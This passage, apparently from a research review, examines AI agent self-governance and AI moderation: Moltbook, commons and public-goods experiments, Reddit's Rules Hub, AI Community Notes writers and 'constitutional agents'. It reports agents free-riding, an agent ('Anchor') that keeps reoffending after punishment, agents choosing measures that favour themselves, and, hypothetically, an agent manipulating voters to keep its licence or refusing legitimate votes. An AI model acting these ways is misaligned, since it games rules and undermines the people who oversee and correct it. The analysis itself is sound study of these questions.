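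Some agents addressed offenders directly. Feng and colleagues cite a study by Manik and Wang, which found that posts urging agents to do something were more likely to draw replies warning against unsafe behaviour. Such a warning could protect other readers even if the offender ignored it.

Agents also had a stronger tool, the downvote, but hardly used it. Downvotes typically make up 10% to 20% of votes on Reddit. On Moltbook, they made up about 0.6% of votes on posts (19,340, against 3.2 million upvotes), and 6.7 million comments received only 1,084 downvotes. Zerhoudi and colleagues, who looked mainly at behaviour of this kind, found no evidence that agents enforced norms, while Feng and colleagues found objections in what agents wrote. These findings can both be right, because the agents had plenty of affective voice but rarely used the small amount of effective voice that a downvote gave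 them.

There is therefore little evidence of Ostrom's graduated sanctions. To show enforcement, a study would have to follow agents that others had criticised and check whether they stopped the behaviour, or whether anyone then removed their posts.

### Who did the moderating?

Most of the limits that had a visible effect came from Moltbook itself. Zerhoudi and colleagues recovered old versions of its instruction files and compared the agents' behaviour before and after each change. Four changes stand out:

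| Date (2026) | What Moltbook changed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| 8 February | Strict limits on posts and comments in an agent's first 24 hours | Average actions on the first day fell from 33 to 4 |
| 14 February | A ban on promoting cryptocurrency in the largest submolt | Cryptocurrency posts there fell from about 24,000 a day to 4,200 |
| 25 February | A maths puzzle before a post could appear, and looser rules on following other agents | Posts rose by 160%, and the share marked as spam rose from 8% to 16% |
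| About 1 March | A new checklist that told agents not to post just because time had passed | Posts fell by 48% |

Zerhoudi and colleagues conclude that agents respond to hard constraints but not to soft guidance. The files had long encouraged agents to upvote helpful posts, but few did. When the March checklist made upvoting an explicit step, the share of comments with an upvote rose only from 4.4% to 4.8%. However, the study covers just four days after the change.

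The distinction is less clear than this suggests. The February ban and the March instruction were also just sentences in a file, and agents seem to have followed them, perhaps because they were explicit prohibitions. The study also can't separate the effects of these changes from everything else happening on a very new site. In Feng and colleagues' data, token messages peaked on 9 February, so some of the fall after the ban would probably have happened anyway. Cryptocurrency posts later rebounded to more than half of all posts in that submolt.

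A single edit to a file on Moltbook's server could change what tens of thousands of agents did the next day. The agents didn't vote on these files, and nothing they said to one another had a comparable effect. In this respect, Moltbook was more like a platform run by staff than a self-governing community.

### Votes, spam and manipulation

On Moltbook, a few accounts received nearly all the upvotes. *Let There Be Claws* (Price, AlMuhanna and colleagues, 2026) reports a Gini coefficient of 0.60 for posts and 0.99 for upvotes over the site's first 12 days, where 0 means every account has the same amount and 1 means one account has everything. One account had 235,000 karma but only four posts, so high karma would have been a poor reason to make an agent a moderator. Votes might have helped the agents govern themselves if they had reflected the quality of posts, as Slashdot's ratings mostly did.

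Activity was also very uneven. *Social Simulacra in the Wild* (Goyal, Pal and colleagues, 2026) compared five submolts with Reddit forums on the same subjects. The most active 1% of agents wrote 48% of the content, while the most active 1% of Reddit users wrote 13.5%. Human communities also depend heavily on a few members, but fatigue limits how much a person writes. The busiest agent wrote 4,219 posts and comments in two weeks, and the busiest person wrote 216.

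10a Labs classified 18% of 228,684 posts as harmful. Most of these were classified as "manipulative", a category that covers pressure and false authority. The classifier was least reliable in this category. Only 1.5% of all posts were clearly malicious, such as scams or attempts to steal passwords. The agents' votes did not discourage harmful content. In data from Zerhoudi and colleagues, the ten accounts that produced the most harmful content received 80,291 upvotes and 218 downvotes.

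The studies disagree about whether anyone ran many agents at once. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that nearly every linked X account controlled a single agent, and concluded that there were no bot farms. 10a Labs found two coordinated spam campaigns, with up to 5,000 posts in a minute. Some operators may have created a new X account for each agent, which could explain both findings. About 71% of the linked X accounts had neither a picture nor a description, as we would expect of throwaway accounts, but many real people also leave these blank.

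### Can agents share a lake?

In an experiment, researchers can control everything the agents are told. In 2024, Piatti and colleagues published GovSim, which tested whether agents could avoid the overuse that Garrett Hardin predicted for a shared pasture. In one version, five agents fish in a lake that can hold 100 tonnes of fish. Each month, every agent decides how much to catch, the agents discuss the situation, and the remaining fish double, up to the 100-tonne limit.

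When the lake is full at 100 tonnes, each of the five agents can take 10 tonnes, because the remaining 50 will double to 100. If each takes 15, only 25 remain, which double to 50. Taking 10 each the next month then empties the lake. The agents can talk about restraint, but they have no way to punish anyone.

Piatti and colleagues ran 15 models in three such scenarios. *Guardrails Between Agents* (Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin, 2026) reports that the resource collapsed in 43 of the 45 combinations of model and scenario. Those models are now very old, so the result is weak evidence about current agents. It does show that discussion alone wasn't enough to prevent collapse among models that could discuss the problem fluently.

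Newer models have also had mixed results when they governed themselves. Hyland-Wood and colleagues describe Emergence World, a simulated town in which ten agents could vote, make laws and commit crimes. The town had a constitution and a police station, but reporting a crime had no effect. With Grok 4.1 Fast, all ten agents died within four days amid extreme violence. All ten also died with GPT-5-mini, but with little violence. By contrast, another town settled into stable government by discussion. The experiment ran only one town for each model, so chance may explain part of the difference. When Hyland-Wood and colleagues rebuilt the town and ran it three times under identical rules, the number of crimes ranged from 0 to 33.

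### One round of a public-goods game

To find out whether punishment helps, economists often use a public-goods game. Four players each receive 20 points and decide how many to contribute to a common pool. Every point in the pool then pays 0.4 points to each of the four, whoever contributed it:

payoff = 20 − own contribution + 0.4 × total contributions

A player who contributes a point gets back only 0.4, but the group as a whole gets 1.6. In the version with punishment, players then see what the others contributed and can pay 1 point to take 3 points away from somebody. Suppose three players contribute everything and the fourth decides what to do:

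| What happens | Each of the three | The fourth player |
|---|---|---|
| The fourth contributes 20 | 32 | 32 |
| The fourth contributes nothing | 24 | 44 |
| The fourth contributes nothing, and each of the others spends 2 points on punishment | 22 | 26 |

Without punishment, the fourth player gains 12 points by contributing nothing. To punish, the others give up 6 points in total and take away 18, so the fourth player would have done better to contribute. The others are worse off for now, but each will gain 8 points a round if the fourth player contributes from then on. Each would also rather leave the punishing to the other two, which is the dilemma Ostrom described for anyone who polices a commons.

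People usually respond as the arithmetic suggests. Fehr and Gächter showed in 2000 that punishment by other players sustains cooperation. *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026) reviews earlier experiments in which people who could choose between groups tended to move to one with sanctions. People dislike losing points they can exchange for money, and many are probably also embarrassed or angry at being singled out.

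For an AI agent, the punishment is a line in its next prompt showing that it has 26 points. This will change its behavior only if the prompt still includes the earlier round and the model connects the loss with its own choice, expects the others to punish it again, and is trying to get as many points as possible. An agent instructed to do something else can understand the punishment and carry on. Its operator loses nothing unless the points are worth something outside the game.

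### Punishment that made cooperation worse

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues tested this in *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) with a public-goods game in which players could choose a group with sanctions. *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (2026) reports that conventional models in that game contributed 69% to 94% of what they could, while reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, contributed 27% to 63%. The reasoning models, from OpenAI's o1 and o3 series, worked out explicitly that they would gain more by contributing less, and they often avoided the group with sanctions. OpenAI has since replaced these models several times, so the figures are mainly of historical interest.

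In August 2026, Bin Tareaf tested eleven language models on ten rounds of the game in the example above (*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*). Eight models contributed about as much as people do in the first round, but none did in the last. People's contributions normally fall over time when there is no punishment, but seven models' contributions rose.

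Punishment raises contributions among people, but when Bin Tareaf gave AI agents the option to punish, contributions in the final round fell significantly in four of the nine models for which the comparison was possible. In one model, they fell by about half of the 20 points. Contributions fell most in the models that spent the most on punishment. Two models never punished anyone, and their contributions didn't change.

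One reason may be that agents punish the wrong players. Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, found that agents running on Qwen 2.5, an older family of models, punished players who contributed more, and that punishment did not increase cooperation. Punishing high contributors, which some groups of people also do, would make punishment useless for enforcing a rule.

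Bin Tareaf's models were small enough to run on a single consumer graphics card, and the leading models may behave quite differently. Some of the small ones hardly seemed to respond to payoffs. In another game, reversing the order of the two options reduced one model's cooperation by 58 percentage points. We can't expect a fine of a few points to reliably affect a model like that.

The only model in the study with special training in reasoning did follow payoffs. In a bargaining game, Bin Tareaf guaranteed players 40 points if they rejected an offer, and this model almost always rejected offers below 40 and accepted offers of 40 or more. None of the other models got this right. A model that calculates like this might free-ride whenever nobody punishes it and contribute whenever punishment is certain and large enough. If so, reasoning models would need sanctions more than other models do,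 but would also respond to them better.

### An agent that kept reoffending

Hyland-Wood and colleagues tested punishment in their rebuilt town with ten agents, all running on a non-reasoning version of Grok 4.20. Agents could report crimes such as theft and intimidation. If the simulation accepted a report as proven, the offender lost Influence, a score that affected its pay.

At first, agents had to walk to the police station to report a crime, and few did. Two versions of the town with punishment had 267 and 260 crimes over five runs each, more than the 191 in the town without punishment. When agents could report from anywhere, they reported about a third of crimes. Crimes fell to 154 in the version where reports often failed for lack of proof, and to 118 in the version where a tamper-proof record of every action proved any report of a real crime.

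An agent called Anchor committed 86% of these crimes and received 54 of the 57 punishments. The median time between a punishment and the same agent's next crime was one simulated hour. Anchor had instructions to "manufacture productive conflict", and in its written reasoning it treated a report as more conflict rather than as something to avoid.

However, even an agent that cared only about its score might have continued. The researchers estimated that an act of intimidation gained an agent 80 points of Influence and that a proven report took away 210. If others report a third of such acts, the expected loss is about 69 points, which is less than the gain. They would have to report about 38% to cancel the gain. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a larger or more frequent punishment would have failed, although Anchor's reasoning suggests that it might have.

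The other nine agents committed 28 crimes when proof was uncertain and 11 when it was certain. The difference is consistent with deterrence, but the researchers had also told the agents in the version with certain proof that every reported crime would be proven, and the agents may have responded to that statement alone. The researchers ran each version five times, and in one pair of runs the version with certain proof had more crime. Two of the researchers also designed the record-keeping system they were testing, though they published their plans in advance and reported every run.

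The agents took part in enforcement here at some risk to themselves, since offenders committed 32 crimes against agents that had reported them. But the researchers had supplied the list of crimes, the reporting tool and the punishment. They could also have stopped Anchor by rewriting its instructions or by having the software refuse criminal actions. In another version, they had the software refuse such actions, and there were no crimes. On the open internet, only an agent's operator can rewrite its instructions.

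Hyland-Wood and colleagues also describe an experiment by Anthropic in which agents came closer to making a rule of their own. Claude agents in a conflict over territory proposed and ran a tournament to decide which of them performed best, and the losers stood down. But the winner had chosen the performance measures, and they favoured it.

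## Can AI do the work of governing a community?

Agents on Moltbook rarely enforced rules on one another, but AI may still be able to enforce rules that people have written. Reddit has been testing this in hundreds of forums. On X, AI already writes most of the fact-checks that volunteers approve.

### Reddit's Rules Hub

Reddit's Rules Hub uses a language model to judge whether a post violates the intent of a rule. Reddit wants it to take over the enforcement that AutoModerator now does by matching words. According to Horne (2026), in *Reddit is letting AI decide when your post breaks the rules*, moderators still write the rules and decide whether Rules Hub queues a suspicious post for them, holds it back, or removes it without their review. They can test a rule on old posts before switching it on, and read the logged reason for each action.

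Reddit tested Rules Hub with moderators from more than 700 communities. In August 2026 it made the tool available to all new subreddits, but said the tool wasn't ready to replace existing systems in large or complicated ones. Scott's *Reddit mods* quotes a moderator who found that Rules Hub could enforce only two of their subreddit's eight rules. A Reddit executive conceded that it was "not even close" to replacing AutoModerator.

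There don't seem to be any published figures on how often Rules Hub is wrong, or how often moderators reverse its decisions. Even a small error rate could matter. Suppose a forum gets 1,000 comments a day, 50 of them break a rule, and the model judges 95% of each kind correctly. It catches about 48 of the 50 violations, but it also flags about 48 of the 950 innocent comments. About half the comments it flags are innocent, so it matters a lot whether moderators review flagged comments in their queue or let the software remove them.

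Testing on old posts would help moderators discover this, if somebody reads the results carefully. Past decisions are an imperfect standard, because the moderators may have made mistakes or changed their minds about a rule.

Reddit also hopes that better detection will let forums rely less on karma and account age (Hutchinson, 2026, *Reddit expands test of moderation tools*). That would make it easier for honest newcomers to participate, but also for people returning after a ban, so forums would depend on the model to tell the two apart.

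Rules Hub gives moderators more control than they have with an AI run by Reddit's staff, but ordinary members gain no new say because moderators choose the rules and settings.

### AI-written Community Notes

Community Notes, the fact-checking system on X, divides the work between volunteers and an algorithm. Volunteers propose short notes that correct or explain misleading posts, and rate each other's notes. The algorithm looks for notes that people who usually disagree with each other find helpful, and X shows these to everyone under the original post.

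Since September 2025, outsiders have been able to run AI writers that propose notes, while people still do the rating. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, who work for SpaceXAI, the company behind X, describe the process:

1. **Choosing posts.** AI writers receive posts that users have flagged, either by requesting a note or by asking X's chatbot Grok something like "is this true?"
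2. **Probation.** A new writer submits at least 50 practice notes. At least 95% must have working links, and at least 98% must pass a check for abuse. Another model predicts whether enough of them would seem helpful to raters.
3. **A quota.** Writers whose notes do well can propose more. Their score is the number of helpful notes minus the number of unhelpful ones, divided by all notes that count. With 15 helpful and 5 unhelpful notes out of 100, a writer scores 10% and may propose 50 notes a day. With 25 helpful and 5 unhelpful, it scores 20% and may propose 500.
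4. **Rating.** Volunteers see a label that identifies the note as AI-generated. The same algorithm then decides whether to show it.

X's quota for AI writers is a sensible way to protect volunteers' time. A writer loses most of its quota if raters dislike its work, whereas curl's limit on open pull requests treats good and bad contributors alike. Of 65 accounts that began probation on X, 32 later published notes. The quota's weakness is that one operator can have several accounts, as SpaceXAI does, though each new account has to pass probation.

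SpaceXAI's own system, the Community Writer, wrote 41% of all proposed notes in June 2026 and 52% of those that raters found helpful, while using only 22% of the ratings. It needs fewer ratings partly because it deletes notes that seem likely to fail, sometimes after only three people have rated them.

The number of helpful notes per day rose by 86% in roughly the year after X admitted AI writers. We can't tell how much of that increase would have happened anyway, but it is hard to see what else could have caused such a large one. Among posts with a helpful note in June, 42% had no note proposed by a person. Miller and colleagues infer that volunteers saw the AI note and were satisfied with it. Some volunteers may also have stopped looking for posts to correct because an AI had usually written a note first.

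### Are the AI notes any good?

R Street's *AI Writers on Community Notes* (2026) found that, in seven months of data, 18% of AI notes reached helpful status, more than double the rate for human notes. But when Li and Bakker ran their own AI writer for three months, raters found 13% of its notes helpful, compared with 18% of human notes on the same posts (*AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, 2026).

Neither comparison is quite fair. People can write about any post, including ones few people see, whereas AI writers get posts that users have already flagged. This probably makes the AI notes look better in R Street's figures. Li and Bakker avoided the problem by comparing notes on the same posts, but their AI writer had to wait for users to flag a post, so people usually wrote their notes first. The median human note had 51 ratings and the median AI note had 22, and the algorithm gives lower scores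 to notes with few ratings.

To correct for this, Li and Bakker recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post. The AI notes then did slightly better on average, but the difference in how many reached helpful status was not significant. When people rated an AI note and a human note on the same post differently, they preferred the AI note 54% of the time.

On a scale from 0 to 1, left-leaning and neutral raters scored the AI notes about 0.10 higher than human notes, but right-leaning raters scored them only about 0.01 higher. That is still a good result for a system that has to satisfy both sides.

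R Street reports a more flattering measure that counts only fully reviewed notes. By this measure, 89% of AI notes succeeded, compared with 69% of human notes. The measure could overstate the quality of a writer's notes if the writer deletes weak ones before raters reach a verdict. Columbia Journalism Review found that AI notes were not obviously better or worse than human ones, and that they differed greatly between developers.

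Li and Bakker's AI writer often took jokes, satire or opinions literally and corrected them. Among raters who had some criticism, 37% said the AI note wasn't needed, compared with 26% for human notes. On X, an unneeded note wastes raters' time, but an AI moderator that made the same mistake would delete jokes.

People could also improve an AI note rather than just accept or reject it. Engadget's *X's latest Community Notes experiment allows AI to write the first draft* describes a version in which a volunteer requests a note, an AI drafts it, and other volunteers rate the draft and suggest changes.

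### Fixed software or an AI with a charter?

Reddit and X decide how much power AI has on their sites. A self-governing community would want to decide this itself, and would need a way to make sure whoever controls the server carries out its decisions.

For years Schneider's answer was "modular politics", meaning software that holds an administrator's powers and uses them only as the community's procedures dictate. Members of a group chat could add a module for referendums if they wanted to be able to vote out the administrator, or a module for randomly chosen juries if they preferred that. Fixed software seemed necessary because people with technical skills otherwise end up with the power. Social.coop, a Mastodon server governed by its members, expects its technical team to carry out the members' decisions, but the team sometimes does so very slowly or not at all.

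In *Constitutional agents for online governance*, Schneider explains why he now has doubts about modular systems. They are hard to build, and few communities have adopted them. People find ways to exploit fixed rules, as they have in many organisations that run on blockchains. If the rules become complicated enough to prevent this, only experts understand them, and power drifts back to those experts.

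He saw an alternative in two developments. Anthropic guides its model Claude with a readable document of nearly 30,000 words instead of a long list of commands. OpenClaw, the program behind TomWikiAssist, showed that an agent can operate technical systems from plain-language instructions, though the results were often chaotic.

A "constitutional agent" would combine the two. A community would write a charter in ordinary language, including its values and any exact rules, such as the majority needed for an amendment. An AI agent with an administrator's powers would carry out the charter using the platform's existing features. The charter could also require the agent to leave every decision to a person. Communities wouldn't need special software or a programmer, and they could rewrite the charter if it didn't work. This might offer an alternative to implicit feudalism, in which administrators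 rule without accountability.

Schneider says he reached the conclusion reluctantly. Models have biases from their training and can respond differently to the same instructions. He hopes a well-written charter could compensate for the biases, but nobody seems to have tested this in a community. He also cites research by Metagov, an online governance research group he works with. The researchers argue that AI probably just shifts people's effort from governing to managing the bots.

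The shift to managing bots may still be worthwhile if it takes less effort or produces more. Community Notes offers some evidence. 29% of volunteers' ratings of the Community Writer's notes go to notes that X ends up showing, compared with 17% of ratings of notes by the best human writers. But these volunteers only have to press a few buttons. Someone who has to work out why an agent misread the charter, change the wording and check that the change hasn't caused another problem may not save any time.

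In the attack on Beanstalk, the software carried out a vote to hand over the assets because the vote met the formal requirements. A constitutional agent might have recognized the proposal as theft and refused. But such an agent could also refuse a legitimate vote, and members can't know in advance exactly when it would. Somebody might also persuade the agent that an honest vote was fraudulent, which is impossible with a program that only counts votes.

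Schneider suggests, among other safeguards, letting a supermajority vote override the agent. This would work only if something other than the agent counted the votes and could switch the agent off. Otherwise the vote would bind the agent no more than LambdaMOO's ballots bound the wizards. A simple fixed program could do both, so a community that wanted a constitutional agent would probably still need a little modular politics underneath it.

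### How could members control the agent?

A charter can seem clear until an agent applies it to a case nobody anticipated. Members may then discover that they disagree, as Wikipedia's editors did over HagermanBot. In *Botender*, Kuo, Seering and colleagues (2026) try to bring out such disagreements earlier.

Botender lets any member of a community propose a change to the instructions of the community's bot without writing code. It then generates situations in which the new instructions might have unwelcome effects or divide opinion, and shows what the bot would do in each. For example, if members want the bot to welcome every newcomer warmly, Botender might show it greeting someone whose first message is an advertisement, so they can decide whether they want that. Members vote on the cases, edit the instructions and put the change into effect once enough of them agree.

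Kuo and colleagues compared these cases with ordinary generated test cases in an online experiment. Participants thought Botender's cases revealed more ways to improve the bot and were more likely to bring out disagreements. The researchers then ran Botender in six communities on the chat platform Discord for five days, and members used it to adapt their bots to local needs.

Five days is long enough to show that people can use the system, but too short to show whether they would keep using it after the novelty wore off. The most active members might also write all the instructions, as they do with written rules. Still, case-based testing seems useful for any community that gives an AI a charter, and it requires much less technical knowledge than reading code.

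*Resourced Authority* (Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme, 2026) proposes giving members control over the computing power an agent runs on. Members spend a special currency either to keep the agent running or to stop it, and the chips would not run it without a valid licence. Each side's strength is the square of the sum of the square roots of its contributions, so many small contributions count for more than one large one. If five supporters pay 4 each, their strength is (2 + 2 + 2 + 2 + 2)² = 100. One objector who pays 36 has a strength of only 36, so the agent can run even though the supporters paid only 20 in total.

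This works only if each account belongs to a different person. If the objector divided the 36 equally among three accounts, their strength would be 108 and they would win. The proposal assumes that somebody has verified everyone's identity. Chandra and colleagues also leave open how to prevent the agent from manipulating the people who vote on it, for example by behaving especially well until they renew its licence. The proposal excludes agents that could do irreversible harm, since members could stop such an agent only after it had done the damage.

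### Could a model supplier become an unelected ruler?

If thousands of communities used the same model as a judge, its developer could change how all of them enforced their rules by releasing a new version. No moderator would have to edit a rule, and members might not notice the change. The developer would have this influence from the start, even if it didn't want it, whereas the Croatian group needed years to take control of one encyclopedia.

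*Reddit’s new Rules Hub uses AI to enforce moderation by intent* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that Reddit has more than 100,000 communities and has promised not to change existing enforcement until moderators have helped test the replacements. If Reddit keeps that promise, moderators will have some influence over the change, but they will have fewer outside tools to switch to once the public API closes.

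Anyone can apply to run an AI writer for X's Community Notes, but eight of these writers produced just over half of all visible notes in the first three weeks of May 2026, according to Indicator's *8 AI bots now write 50% of X's Community Notes*. By June, SpaceXAI's own writer alone was producing more than half of the helpful notes. The company that runs the site and maintains the algorithm for choosing notes therefore also writes most of the notes chosen.

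The system has real safeguards. The Community Writer uses the same public interface and quota as its rivals, and SpaceXAI has published its code. The rating algorithm's code and data are public too, so outsiders can check whether the company favours itself. Most importantly, volunteers can reject a note. But they can't approve one that nobody proposed, so whoever writes most of the notes has a lot of influence over which posts get corrected.

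A community that dislikes its AI supplier can easily move a plain-language charter to another company's model, whereas a forum that left Reddit would lose Rules Hub. The new model might interpret the charter differently, so the community should keep a record of past decisions and test every new model or version on them before letting it act.

A community could also run an open-weight model, which anyone can download, on its own server. No supplier could then alter or withdraw the model. But whoever maintained the server would gain the kind of power that Schneider wanted to take away from technical experts.

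### Three judges with the same blind spot

A community might try to reduce mistakes by asking three models instead of one and following the majority. How much this helps depends on how often the models make mistakes in the same cases. Suppose each model is wrong 10% of the time. The table compares models that decide independently, models that all give the same answer in a random half of cases and decide independently in the rest, and models that always agree.

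| | One judge wrong | Majority of three wrong | Majority of nine wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 10% | 2.8% | 0.1% |
| Same answer in half of cases | 10% | 6.4% | 5.0% |
| Always the same answer | 10% | 10% | 10% |

If three independent judges are each wrong 10% of the time, their majority vote is wrong 2.8% of the time. This is the chance that exactly two are wrong (3 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 2.7%) plus the chance that all three are (0.1%). If judges share half of their answers, the error rate never falls below 5%, however many judges there are.

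Replacing one of the three models with an equally accurate, independent person wouldn't help in the middle case. The majority would still be wrong 6.4% of the time, because the two remaining models would outvote the person whenever they made the same mistake. Letting the person block removals would be safer, but the person would then have to review everything the models voted to remove.

Real models do share mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 of them in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of test questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Models from the same company tended to make more similar errors, but larger and more accurate models made similar errors even when they came from different companies. All these models are old by now, but the pattern gives little reason to expect better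 ones to be more independent.

The 60% can't be used directly in the table because it describes which wrong answer the models chose, and judges who decide only whether to remove a post have just one wrong answer available. A community would need to know how often two judges are wrong about the same post, which it could measure by testing them on 1,000 old cases that people had decided carefully. If each judge was wrong in 100 cases, two independent judges would both be wrong in about 10, while two that shared half of their answers would both be wrong in about 55.

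Another possible remedy comes from Community Notes, whose algorithm gives more weight to agreement between people who usually disagree. A community could choose AI judges on the same principle. The community would first have to find models that disagree for good reasons, since a model that disagrees only because it makes errors would also look independent.

### Are human moderators any better?

Many objections to AI judges apply to people too. Human moderators are few (r/AskReddit has had 33 for more than 44 million members). They have friends and enemies, and connections sometimes affect their decisions, as Grisel found on Wikipedia. They also make the same mistakes as each other, particularly when they agree on a decision in a private chat beforehand. A community should therefore compare an AI judge with the moderators it actually has, who may be too tired to read a long discussion before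 deciding.

AI judges may be easier to test for favouritism than human ones. Researchers could give a model the same dispute twice with the usernames exchanged and see whether the ruling changed. They can't easily do this with Wikipedia's arbitrators, who often know the people involved and would remember the first version. A community could also hide the names permanently, although a judge sometimes needs to know that somebody has broken the same rule before.

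A model is harder to hold accountable than a human moderator. Members can ask a moderator to explain a decision and, in some communities, vote that moderator out. A model can also produce an explanation, but the explanation may not give the real reason for the decision, and replacing the model doesn't punish anyone. The moderators who let it remove posts would have to answer for its mistakes. They would also need to hear appeals themselves, because a second model might well repeat the first one's error.

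Appeals alone would miss many mistakes, since newcomers may leave without complaining. Moderators could also check a random sample of removals each week to estimate their error rate with little work. Reddit could publish these rates for the forums that use Rules Hub, so that members could compare forums.

When a moderator is unfair, members can often move to another forum with different moderators. Moving helps less when one model serves many communities. If the same model moderated every forum, someone whose jokes it kept misclassifying as insults would have the same trouble wherever they went.
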